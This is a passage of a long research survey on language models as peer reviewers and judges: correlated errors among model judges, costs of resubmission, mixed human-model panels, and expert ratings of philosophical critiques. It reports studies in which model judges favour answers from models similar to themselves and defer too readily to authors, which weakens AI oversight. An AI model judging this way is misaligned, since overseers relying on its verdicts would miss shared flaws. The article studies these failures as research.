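|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 29.8% | 62% | 41.1% |
| Cautious explorers | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |

The effect on careers comes through money. Each agent starts with 100 units, and a year of research costs 10, so an agent that never receives a grant can afford at most ten years. Resubmitting a paper costs another 5. Grant panels consider the applicant's publication record, and explorers received less funding than cautious explorers. In the early years, explorers were more likely than the others to remain active, but this reversed as the effects of rejection and lost funding accumulated.

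Individual papers showed the same pattern. Acceptance fell from 48.0% for the papers closest to an author's recent work to 21.8% for the most distant, although the average review score fell only from 2.45 to 2.28. The distant papers that were accepted received about twice as many citations in the first three years, possibly because they had been held to a higher standard.

The model reviewers couldn't know that an author had changed topics, because review was anonymous and they did not see the author's earlier papers. The lower scores for researchers who changed topics must therefore have come from something in the papers or in how they compared with other submissions. For example, an agent entering an unfamiliar field may choose less suitable papers from the literature. The result shows how a small disadvantage in review can reduce the number of explorers over time, but it doesn't establish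 that the reviewers disliked novelty.

A community with many explorers didn't stay the most diverse either. In ten matched sets of worlds, those with mostly explorers covered a broad range of topics at first, then lost many researchers. Over the decade, worlds with mostly cautious explorers spread their research more evenly across topics than those with mostly explorers or exploiters. In the three largest worlds, all 53 available research directions still had active researchers at the end, even though about half of the 5,000 original researchers had left. These results measure diversity of topics, not of opinions, since the researchers working on each direction could all agree with one another.

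### The cost of resubmission

Jin and colleagues also tested whether reviewing becomes more work because more people submit papers or because rejected papers return. They ran one world for each combination, with these results in year ten:

| Condition | Submissions | Reviews per active researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 193 | 2.25 |
| More researchers each year | 364 | 2.07 |
| Resubmission allowed | 489 | 6.64 |
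| Both | 867 | 5.48 |

New researchers both submit and review papers, so the workload per person hardly changes. A resubmitted paper needs three more reviews but adds no new reviewer. With resubmission alone, agents resubmitted 84% of rejected papers, and papers rejected at least once averaged 3.84 attempts.

Stricter conferences added to the reviewing load. When the acceptance rate fell from 28% to 20.3% over the decade, reviewers who received any papers handled 5.5 a year by the end, compared with 4.6 when the rate stayed at 30%. The number of new papers was almost the same in both conditions. The increase is unsurprising, because rejecting more papers leaves more to resubmit, but with only one simulated world per condition, the exact figures could change in another run.

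Resubmission gives a bad paper several chances to benefit from a lucky score. This is a greater risk than the extra reviewing, because model reviews cost little. A fixed quota limits how many papers are accepted each year but still lets persistent authors resubmit. When good papers are rare, a designer would want a strict reviewer, which rejects more papers and so leads to more resubmissions.

### Showing the author's name

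SUTO normally hides authors' names. In a separate experiment, reviewers scored the same papers with and without the first author's name and institution. Including these details raised scores by an average of 0.055 points on the five-point scale, and by 0.077 points in a follow-up with 120 papers. Both increases were statistically significant. Adding the reviewer's connection to the author, such as a shared collaborator, made no further difference on average.

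The names were pseudonyms, so the reviewers couldn't have recognised a famous researcher. This makes the result different from the bias toward prestigious authors that other studies have found. Showing names could still affect a ranking if only some papers had them. An increase of 0.055 is about a third of the difference in average score between the papers closest to an author's recent work and those furthest from it, and one of these groups was accepted less than half as often as the other.

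### Can errors spread through the record?

None of these simulations tests what happens when author agents build on a false result that model reviewers have accepted. In *LLM-REVal*, accepted papers leave the process. In SUTO, later papers cite the accepted ones, but those later papers are real ones whose content was fixed years ago. AgentRxiv lets agents build on each other's findings, but its overview doesn't describe a review step.

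*Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community whose agents could also try to replicate published work. The shared registry grew to 68 papers in a run with 10 agents and 274 in a run with 18, and no recorded replication succeeded in either. The papers were records with artificial attributes, and fixed rules decided whether papers were accepted and whether replications succeeded, so the failures don't mean that the papers contained errors. The small number of attempts is more informative. Specialists in the larger run chose replication 11 times, or 0.34% of their actions.

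A direct test could plant a few false results in the record and count how many later papers rely on them, with and without model reviewers. It could also count how many papers challenge the false results and how many of those papers the reviewers accept.

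## Does adding more model reviewers correct their errors?

If one reviewer misses too many flaws, a designer can add more reviewers, but this helps less when the reviewers miss the same flaws.

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of serious flaws, and the filter rejects a paper if any of them finds one. If their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. Now suppose instead that 20% of flaws are invisible to all three, which is a shared blind spot, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. But the share of flaws that all three miss is now

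0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 20.0% |

When reviewers share the blind spot, adding a second one helps somewhat, but adding eight more hardly helps at all. Extra reviewers can also do harm, because each may wrongly object to a good paper. If each reviewer reports a nonexistent serious flaw in 10% of good papers, and these errors are independent, at least one of three reviewers will do so in 27% of good papers. If reviewers miss the same flaws but raise false alarms independently, a larger panel would reject many more good papers and catch few extra bad ones.

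### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so testing for shared errors means looking at the questions they get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. People who were wrong would also agree more often than chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers adjusted for shared developers and architectures.

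Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, if two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are independent, they will agree on 52% of the questions. Both are right on 49%, and they choose the same wrong option on another 3%. If they agree on 76% instead, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just its final answer. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy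 on both benchmarks they used.

Two studies from 2026 tested models as judges, which is closer to reviewing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

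where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

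Panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent annotators across three datasets. The comparison with models favours the humans, because the study treated the majority view of the same pool of annotators as the correct answer. If most annotators were wrong about an item and all the models were right, the study would count the models as sharing an error.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included newer models. Its judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt. The table shows results for four panels on the same 400 pairs.

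| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

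The three models from different companies had the most correlated errors, and erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still the most accurate, because each model was rarely wrong. But it was only about one percentage point more accurate than a typical member of the panel, so a designer would have gained little by paying for three judges instead of one.

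In the example with a shared blind spot, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.58, close to the 0.56 in the table. This similarity doesn't show that leading models can't detect 20% of the flaws in papers. The table's figure comes from a different task, choosing between two responses, and misses can also be correlated because some flaws are harder to detect than others, even if none are undetectable.

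Models' errors coincide in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions.

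### When the author has the same blind spot

A model judge is also more likely to accept a mistake that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and mark. This is partly because more accurate models also resemble the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

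This could make the filter much weaker in a simulated research community than tests on human papers suggest, because an author agent can check its own paper before submitting it. Suppose the agent has the same blind spot as the reviewers in the example, and independently catches other flaws at the same rate. It will remove 70% of its paper's flaws, and two-thirds of those left will be invisible to every reviewer. The submitted paper would have fewer flaws, but a reviewer that misses 30% of the flaws in other papers would miss about 71% of the flaws in this one.

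### Do model reviewers find the same flaws?

The most direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' study, in which scientists judged individual criticisms of *Nature*-family papers. Two model reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three models together still raised more of the good human criticisms than one did, 59.2% compared with 36.3%, but they would have raised about 74% if they had been independent. Human reviewers would probably also fall short of independence, since some problems are easier to spot than others.

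In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven of 100 planted errors, which gives a rough estimate of a blind spot's size. A panel of all the systems would have missed at least those 7%, which is much lower than the 20% in the example.

Baumann and colleagues compared whole reviews instead of separate criticisms. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured the similarity between these lists, with 1 as the maximum. For 60 ICLR 2026 papers, two human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 and two AI reviews 0.882. The gap between human and AI reviews was larger when the reviews were of different papers. Similarity was then 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase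 in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

Among reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, the difference across papers was far smaller, at 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The AI-generated reviews came from many people using different models and prompts, which may have made them more varied. Some reviews labelled human may also have involved AI.

The scores in the 60-paper experiment show how little averaging can achieve when reviewers share the same tastes. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If those figures held for every pair of reviewers, the average score of *n* AI reviewers would have a correlation with a human score of

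0.15 × √(*n* / (1 + 0.49(*n* − 1))).

This is 0.18 for three reviewers and cannot exceed 0.21. The average would become very stable, and a designer might mistake that stability for accuracy.

### Similar wording or the same criticism?

Baumann and colleagues' measure can't separate style from content. Two reviews might use the same stock phrases to point out different errors, which wouldn't weaken the filter. They might also describe the same error in different words, in which case the second review adds nothing. When the researchers looked only at weaknesses and questions, the gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper grew relative to the ordinary variation in similarity, so summaries and polite praise don't explain it. Style could still contribute, though, because reviews can also phrase weaknesses in similar ways.

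Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, counted distinct problems by having a language model list those in each review and group the ones that matched. Overlap was the number of problems two reviews shared, divided by the number in the review that raised fewer. Among ICLR reviews from the same stage of the process, overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one. Reviews raised about as many problems as before, but a third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

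Over the same period, the share of reviews that detection software flagged as AI-generated or AI-edited rose from 44.6% to 62.7%. Across both years, pairs of flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. To test whether style alone explained this gap, Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews while keeping their content. Polishing the reviews raised overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9, so wording explains only part of the gap.

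AI use may not explain the whole rise. Overlap between unflagged reviews also increased, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though the software may have missed AI use in some of them. ICLR changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which may have led more reviewers to focus on the same major problems. The number of papers in the sample also doubled, and if a larger share had obvious flaws, reviewers would have agreed more often. The model that matched the problems was more likely to miss a match in papers with no flagged reviews, which would exaggerate the rise, but three other models also found a large rise.

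Even at 21.3% overlap, most of the problems one reviewer raised were missing from the other's review. A third reviewer was still useful, though less useful than a year earlier. The measure counts every problem equally, so it can't show whether the missed problems should have changed the decision.

### Panels of people and models

*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, simulated review panels with different shares of human and model reviewers, using data from a large computer-science conference. As the share of models increased, decisions became more positive and shifted towards applied topics and away from foundational and critical work. If this happened in a simulated research community, each round of accepted papers would steer later authors further towards applied work. The shift in topics doesn't prove that panels with more models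 chose worse papers, since the human panels could have been biased in the other direction.

By contrast, the ICML 2026 experiment seems to show that allowing reviewers limited use of language models made little difference to scores or acceptance. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors would allow such use and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the policy that banned it. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. The organisers also randomly assigned policies to some reviewers who were willing to follow either. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

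But these figures compare policies, and many reviewers didn't follow theirs. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. Detection software classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. By that measure, the policy determined whether a review was human-written in only about 13% of cases. If the policy affected scores only through those reviews, its effect on each one could be almost eight times the difference between the groups. The confidence interval for that effect would run from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the results are compatible with a change of half a point on a six-point scale.

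In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, which suggests a much bigger difference in use. That would narrow the range to about a tenth of a point either way. But the most common uses were polishing a review and understanding the paper, which are less likely to change a verdict. The result is fairly good evidence that this kind of help doesn't shift scores much on average, but weak evidence about reviews in which a model does the judging, which both policies prohibited.

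Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers disobeying the policy can't alone explain the result, because the policy did change how much reviewers used models. That is reasonable, but the averages could be equal even if the policy changed which papers the conference accepted and which flaws reviewers found. Human area chairs also oversaw the process under both policies, so the experiment didn't test what happens in a simulated community where models replace everyone.

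### Different models and different information

Using models from several companies, the easiest remedy, seems to help little. On the two leaderboards, having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 7 and 2 percentage points, so most of the agreement would remain if the models came from different companies. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different families.

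Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models made far more errors, and the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest models on the 400 pairs in the table. On a second dataset, where the strong models were right only about 70% of the time, the mixed panel was 71.3% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the three strong models. Weaker reviewers may therefore be worth adding on tasks where the best models often make errors, but a designer would have to test this on the kind of papers being reviewed.

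Even a different type of model may fail in the same places. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another kind of judge. One possible reason is that human raters follow conventions that the instructions don't mention. If so, every model given those instructions would make the same mistake, and writing the conventions down would be a better remedy than adding reviewers. This might have prevented the objection to the particle-physics paper that kept its simulation details internal.

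Another approach is to give reviewers different information. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system whose repeated runs search the literature along different paths and ask different questions. On the paper's measure of diversity, the system's reviews scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for other automated systems. A reviewer that has found an earlier paper with the same result can raise an objection that reviewers who haven't found it can't, whatever their style.

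Models trained on reviews scored only 0.01 to 0.02. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) also found that training on AI-written reviews bunched the ratings together and made the reviews more alike, although its measure may partly reflect style. A community that retrained its reviewers on their own past reviews would risk losing some of their variety.

### Assigned roles

ReviewerToo gives different roles to copies of a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. Sahu and colleagues tested it on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. The copies acting as a theorist, an empiricist and a "pedagogical" reviewer concerned with clarity each matched the conference's decision on 68% to 72% of papers. A majority vote of all the roles matched it on 75.1%. A metareviewer, which weighed their reviews as an area chair would, matched it on 81.8%. The average human reviewer matched it on 83.9%, but the human reviews had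 helped to determine the decisions.

The roles don't explain all of this improvement. The metareviewer also checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of the literature, and discarded those without support. Its score also varied with the choice of reviewers. It scored 74.8% with the theorist, the empiricist and the pedagogical reviewer, and adding a baseline reviewer lowered this to 61.2%.

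The "critical" and "permissive" reviewers had almost no agreement with the others, but an instruction to be harsh or generous doesn't help a model see a flaw it would otherwise miss. A theorist might examine a proof more closely than an empiricist would, but the study can't show whether that happened because it compared verdicts with ICLR's decisions. To find out, someone could plant several kinds of errors in papers and check whether the full set of roles misses fewer of them than the same number of reviewers who all have one role.

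### Letting reviewers discuss a paper

Discussion helps when one reviewer has found a flaw that the others can confirm. Suppose the filter rejects a paper only if at least two of three reviewers report the flaw. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of flaws, the filter catches 78%. It would catch 97% if a reviewer who found a flaw could always convince the others. With the shared blind spot, such discussion would raise the rate only from 77% to 80%, because no reviewer can bring up a flaw that all of them missed.

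Reviewers can also talk each other out of correct objections. The closest evidence in ReviewerToo concerns replies from a simulated author. After reading them, all three main reviewer roles matched ICLR's decisions less well. The theorist's F1 score fell from 71.9% to 63.6% and the empiricist's from 70.7% to 60.4%, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models defer too readily to authors. Reviewers might defer less to one another, but a designer would be wise to record each verdict before discussion and require new evidence for any change.

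Longer reasoning doesn't make up for a lack of different viewpoints among reviewers. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated, and the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9.

### Keeping some human reviewers

People are the reviewers most likely to catch what models miss. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, models and people raised mostly different points, so replacing one human reviewer on a panel with a model hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but using several models did. This suggests that adding a person to a panel of models would increase variety more than adding another model would.

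That person needn't be an especially good reviewer. Suppose a human who catches only a quarter of flaws, like the average reviewer in the 1998 experiment, joins the three reviewers from the example and catches the same share of the flaws in the models' blind spot. The share of flaws that everyone misses would fall from 20.2% to 15.1%. Adding seven more models instead would lower it only to 20.0%.

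When a community produces thousands of papers, too many for people to read, people can check a random sample of those that every model reviewer accepted. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for judges in general, using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before choosing how to combine votes. In peer review, people could use the sample to estimate how many serious flaws get past the whole panel. Planting errors in papers can measure this with less effort, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

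## Can language models judge philosophical arguments?

If a reviewer misses an error planted in a clinical trial, everyone can agree that the error was there. A review of a paper on free will is harder to assess, because philosophers don't agree on the answer or on how to find it. King and Worthington's comparison included purely qualitative papers, but it tested which review was better, not whether a reviewer's objections would defeat an argument.

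In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions *conceptual*, meaning that they have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but people can still make progress on them by debating arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but that isn't a conceptual question, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, mathematicians can prove that no rule satisfies a certain set of conditions, but they can't prove which of those conditions a fair rule ought to satisfy.

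### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues ask experts how good an argument is rather than which side is right. Few great philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach those. The researchers also expect ratings to be less subjective when the rater sees an argument as a reply to a particular text.

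Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. Bob could object that it gives the wrong answer in cases such as the trolley problem, where most people's judgments depend on more than the consequences, or that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader can assess both objections without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley objection is more central, but it relies on intuition. The infinity objection is harder to dispute, but it is almost irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

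The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions. The positions range from a single statement to a long essay and come mostly from books, magazines, blogs, online forums and philosophy coursework. They cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety, among other topics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

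| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader tell what it is arguing? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one problem? |
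| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

The centrality of the attacked claim multiplied by the strength of the attack measures how much a critique damages the position. A product of 0.25 means someone who had fully accepted the position should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Raters often can't tell whether a critique makes a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so the researchers compare only the products.

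Some of the rules address faults that model reviewers have shown elsewhere. Under them, a critique gains no strength from confident wording or from an appeal to authority, such as noting that most philosophers reject dualism. If two critiques give the same reasons, one that concludes a claim "may not hold" is as strong as one that calls the claim wrong.

### How far experts agree

Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, Oesterheld 211, Alexander Kastner 130 and Linh Chi Nguyen 103. Two people from outside the author team rated 43 and 25. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

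To test their agreement, four of the raters independently rated the same 52 critiques, and the two outsiders rated some of them. The group then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings. Raters were supposed to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. Many arose because raters interpreted a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on its conclusion, and the method relies on this kind of agreement. Still, 0.3 is a wide gap on a scale where 0 means a critique poses no real problem and 0.5 means it poses a significant one.

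Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only other people's active interference can make someone unfree. According to the critique, it is odd to say that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk but someone born without legs is not. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters disagreed about how compelling this example was.

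Another case concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that right into account. In the third case, raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

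These results come from raters who had short texts, a detailed rubric and hours of discussion. Referees at a philosophy journal judge whole papers and usually work separately, so they would probably agree less.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of the positions attacks the view that facts alone never imply anything about what people ought to do. It offers this argument as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
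2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

On this view, both premises are also descriptive, since one is about what a person believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true. The conclusion, a moral claim, follows from them, so the argument seems to get an "ought" from an "is".

Two of the critiques begin in almost the same words, accepting that the argument is valid but denying that it crosses the is-ought gap. The bad one says that the first premise "already contains an 'ought'". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The good one objects that the argument works only if the second premise implies a moral claim, namely that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

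Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. It correctly restated the position's point that the first premise describes what someone believes, but then claimed that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and called this a well-known fallacy.

The mistake is to treat a report of a belief as an assertion of that belief. Someone who says that Tom believes the moon is made of cheese isn't claiming that it is. Likewise, someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can accept the first premise, because it uses "ought" only to report Aunt Dahlia's belief that Bertie has one.

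Opus 4 had the fact it needed, since it described the premise as "grammatically descriptive" before dismissing the point. Its later ratings repeated the error. It gave the critique full marks for correctness because it had already accepted the critique's claim, and high marks overall because it had rated the critique's strength highly. Cooper and colleagues describe the response as one of the model's largest mistakes but a fairly typical kind, in which it reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models examples of good ratings prevented only some of these failures.

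Even the good critique can be disputed. Someone who denied all moral obligations could accept the second premise too, if they thought Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs. So the premise alone doesn't imply that anyone has an obligation, and a defender of the argument could ask why it counts as a moral claim. The experts' high ratings mean that the critique seriously damages the argument as presented, not that it settles whether facts can imply obligations.

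A loose matching rule for measuring overlap would count the two critiques as the same, since the objection in both is that a premise contains a hidden "ought".

### Two ways to score a judge

The first measure, the *weighted pairwise ranking error*, uses pairs of critiques of the same position. A model gets no penalty if it ranks a pair in the same order as the expert. The penalty for reversing the order is the difference between the expert's two overall ratings, and the penalty for rating the critiques equally is half that difference. For example, the penalty for reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 is 0.02. The penalty for preferring the bad Aunt Dahlia critique to the good one would be a full point, because Cooper rated them 0 and 1. The researchers average the penalties for each position and then across positions.

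The second measure compares the ratings themselves, with the following weights:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|,

where Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the expert's. If the expert gave a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall rating count, with equal weight. On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

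The table shows some of the results, with Cooper's ratings as the standard. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Ranking error | Rating loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not given |

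A random judge reverses half of the pairs, so a judge that reversed every pair would have twice its error, or about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore got roughly 23% of the comparisons wrong, if larger differences in the expert's ratings count for more. GPT-4o got about 42% wrong, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance.

A model can order critiques well and still have a high rating loss, because the loss also penalises general leniency. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, ordered critiques better than GPT-4o but had a slightly higher rating loss. The average overall rating in the dataset is just over 0.3, and a judge that gave every critique that rating would have had a lower mean squared error on the overall rating than all but a few leading models.

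The rating loss also allows a comparison with people. Cooper and colleagues scored the other main raters against Cooper's first ratings and compared them with GPT-5 on the same critiques:

| Second expert | Critiques rated by both | Second expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5's ratings were further from Cooper's than those of any of the other three raters, with a loss about 50% higher than Oesterheld's and 28% higher than Kastner's. Much of that loss would remain even if GPT-5 rated as well as they did.

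### Does more reasoning help?

The researchers also compared ten pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, which is smaller than the confidence intervals of around 0.02 either way.

Despite this result, thinking may still help models judge arguments. The standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so the models without a reasoning mode also wrote out some reasoning. The comparison mainly tested whether the extra training behind reasoning modes helped. It didn't, and Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because developers concentrate that training on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

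*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did find a clear benefit from reasoning. It tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a set of judging tasks about chat, safety and reasoning, and the reasoning versions were more accurate. The tasks and models both differ, so either could explain the contrast.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports newer results on the rated critiques. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it reasoned before rating and 0.065 when it gave only a number. Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, had errors of 0.100 with reasoning and 0.108 without. The test was small and used different critiques from the 2025 test, so Opus 4.8's 0.050 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080.

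### Progress since 2025

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) now call it LMCA and combine it with two other tests. One has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about agents whose behaviour others can predict or who interact with copies of themselves. The other checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model that gives a claim a 30% probability shouldn't give a 40% probability to that claim and another both being true.

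Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the combined index, 73.6 out of 100, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. LMCA makes up only 60% of the index, so 73.6 isn't the model's score for judging arguments. The best models were still well below the ceiling on LMCA, though the researchers roughly estimate that models will start to reach it in about a year. One model already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, so the 2025 figures probably understate how well a current model would do.

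According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers expect even a perfect judge to score only about 85. In the model of the NeurIPS 2014 scores, half the variation reflects shared quality, so a perfect judge of that quality would have a correlation of about 0.71 with a single reviewer. Experts thus seem to agree more about these critiques than conference reviewers do about papers, perhaps partly because the dataset contains many very weak critiques, which are easy to agree on.

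### One main rater and some telltale styles

The dataset's main weakness is that it depends on Cooper, whose ratings were the standard for the 2025 results. The other raters agreed with her fairly well, but four of the six raters co-wrote the study, and a small circle of colleagues may share assumptions about what makes a good argument. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters could have produced different results. A philosopher from another tradition might give less credit to a neat counterexample and more to an objection about how the position frames the question. If so, a model could closely match these experts' ratings and still misjudge work in that tradition.

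Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best model judges. This may have corrected oversights, but it could have moved the human standard closer to the models' ratings. In the 52-critique test, she thought seeing the models' judgments helped little compared with rechecking her ratings.

A judge could also do well by recognising a critique's writing style, without following its argument. The model-written critiques are mostly weak, while the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess.

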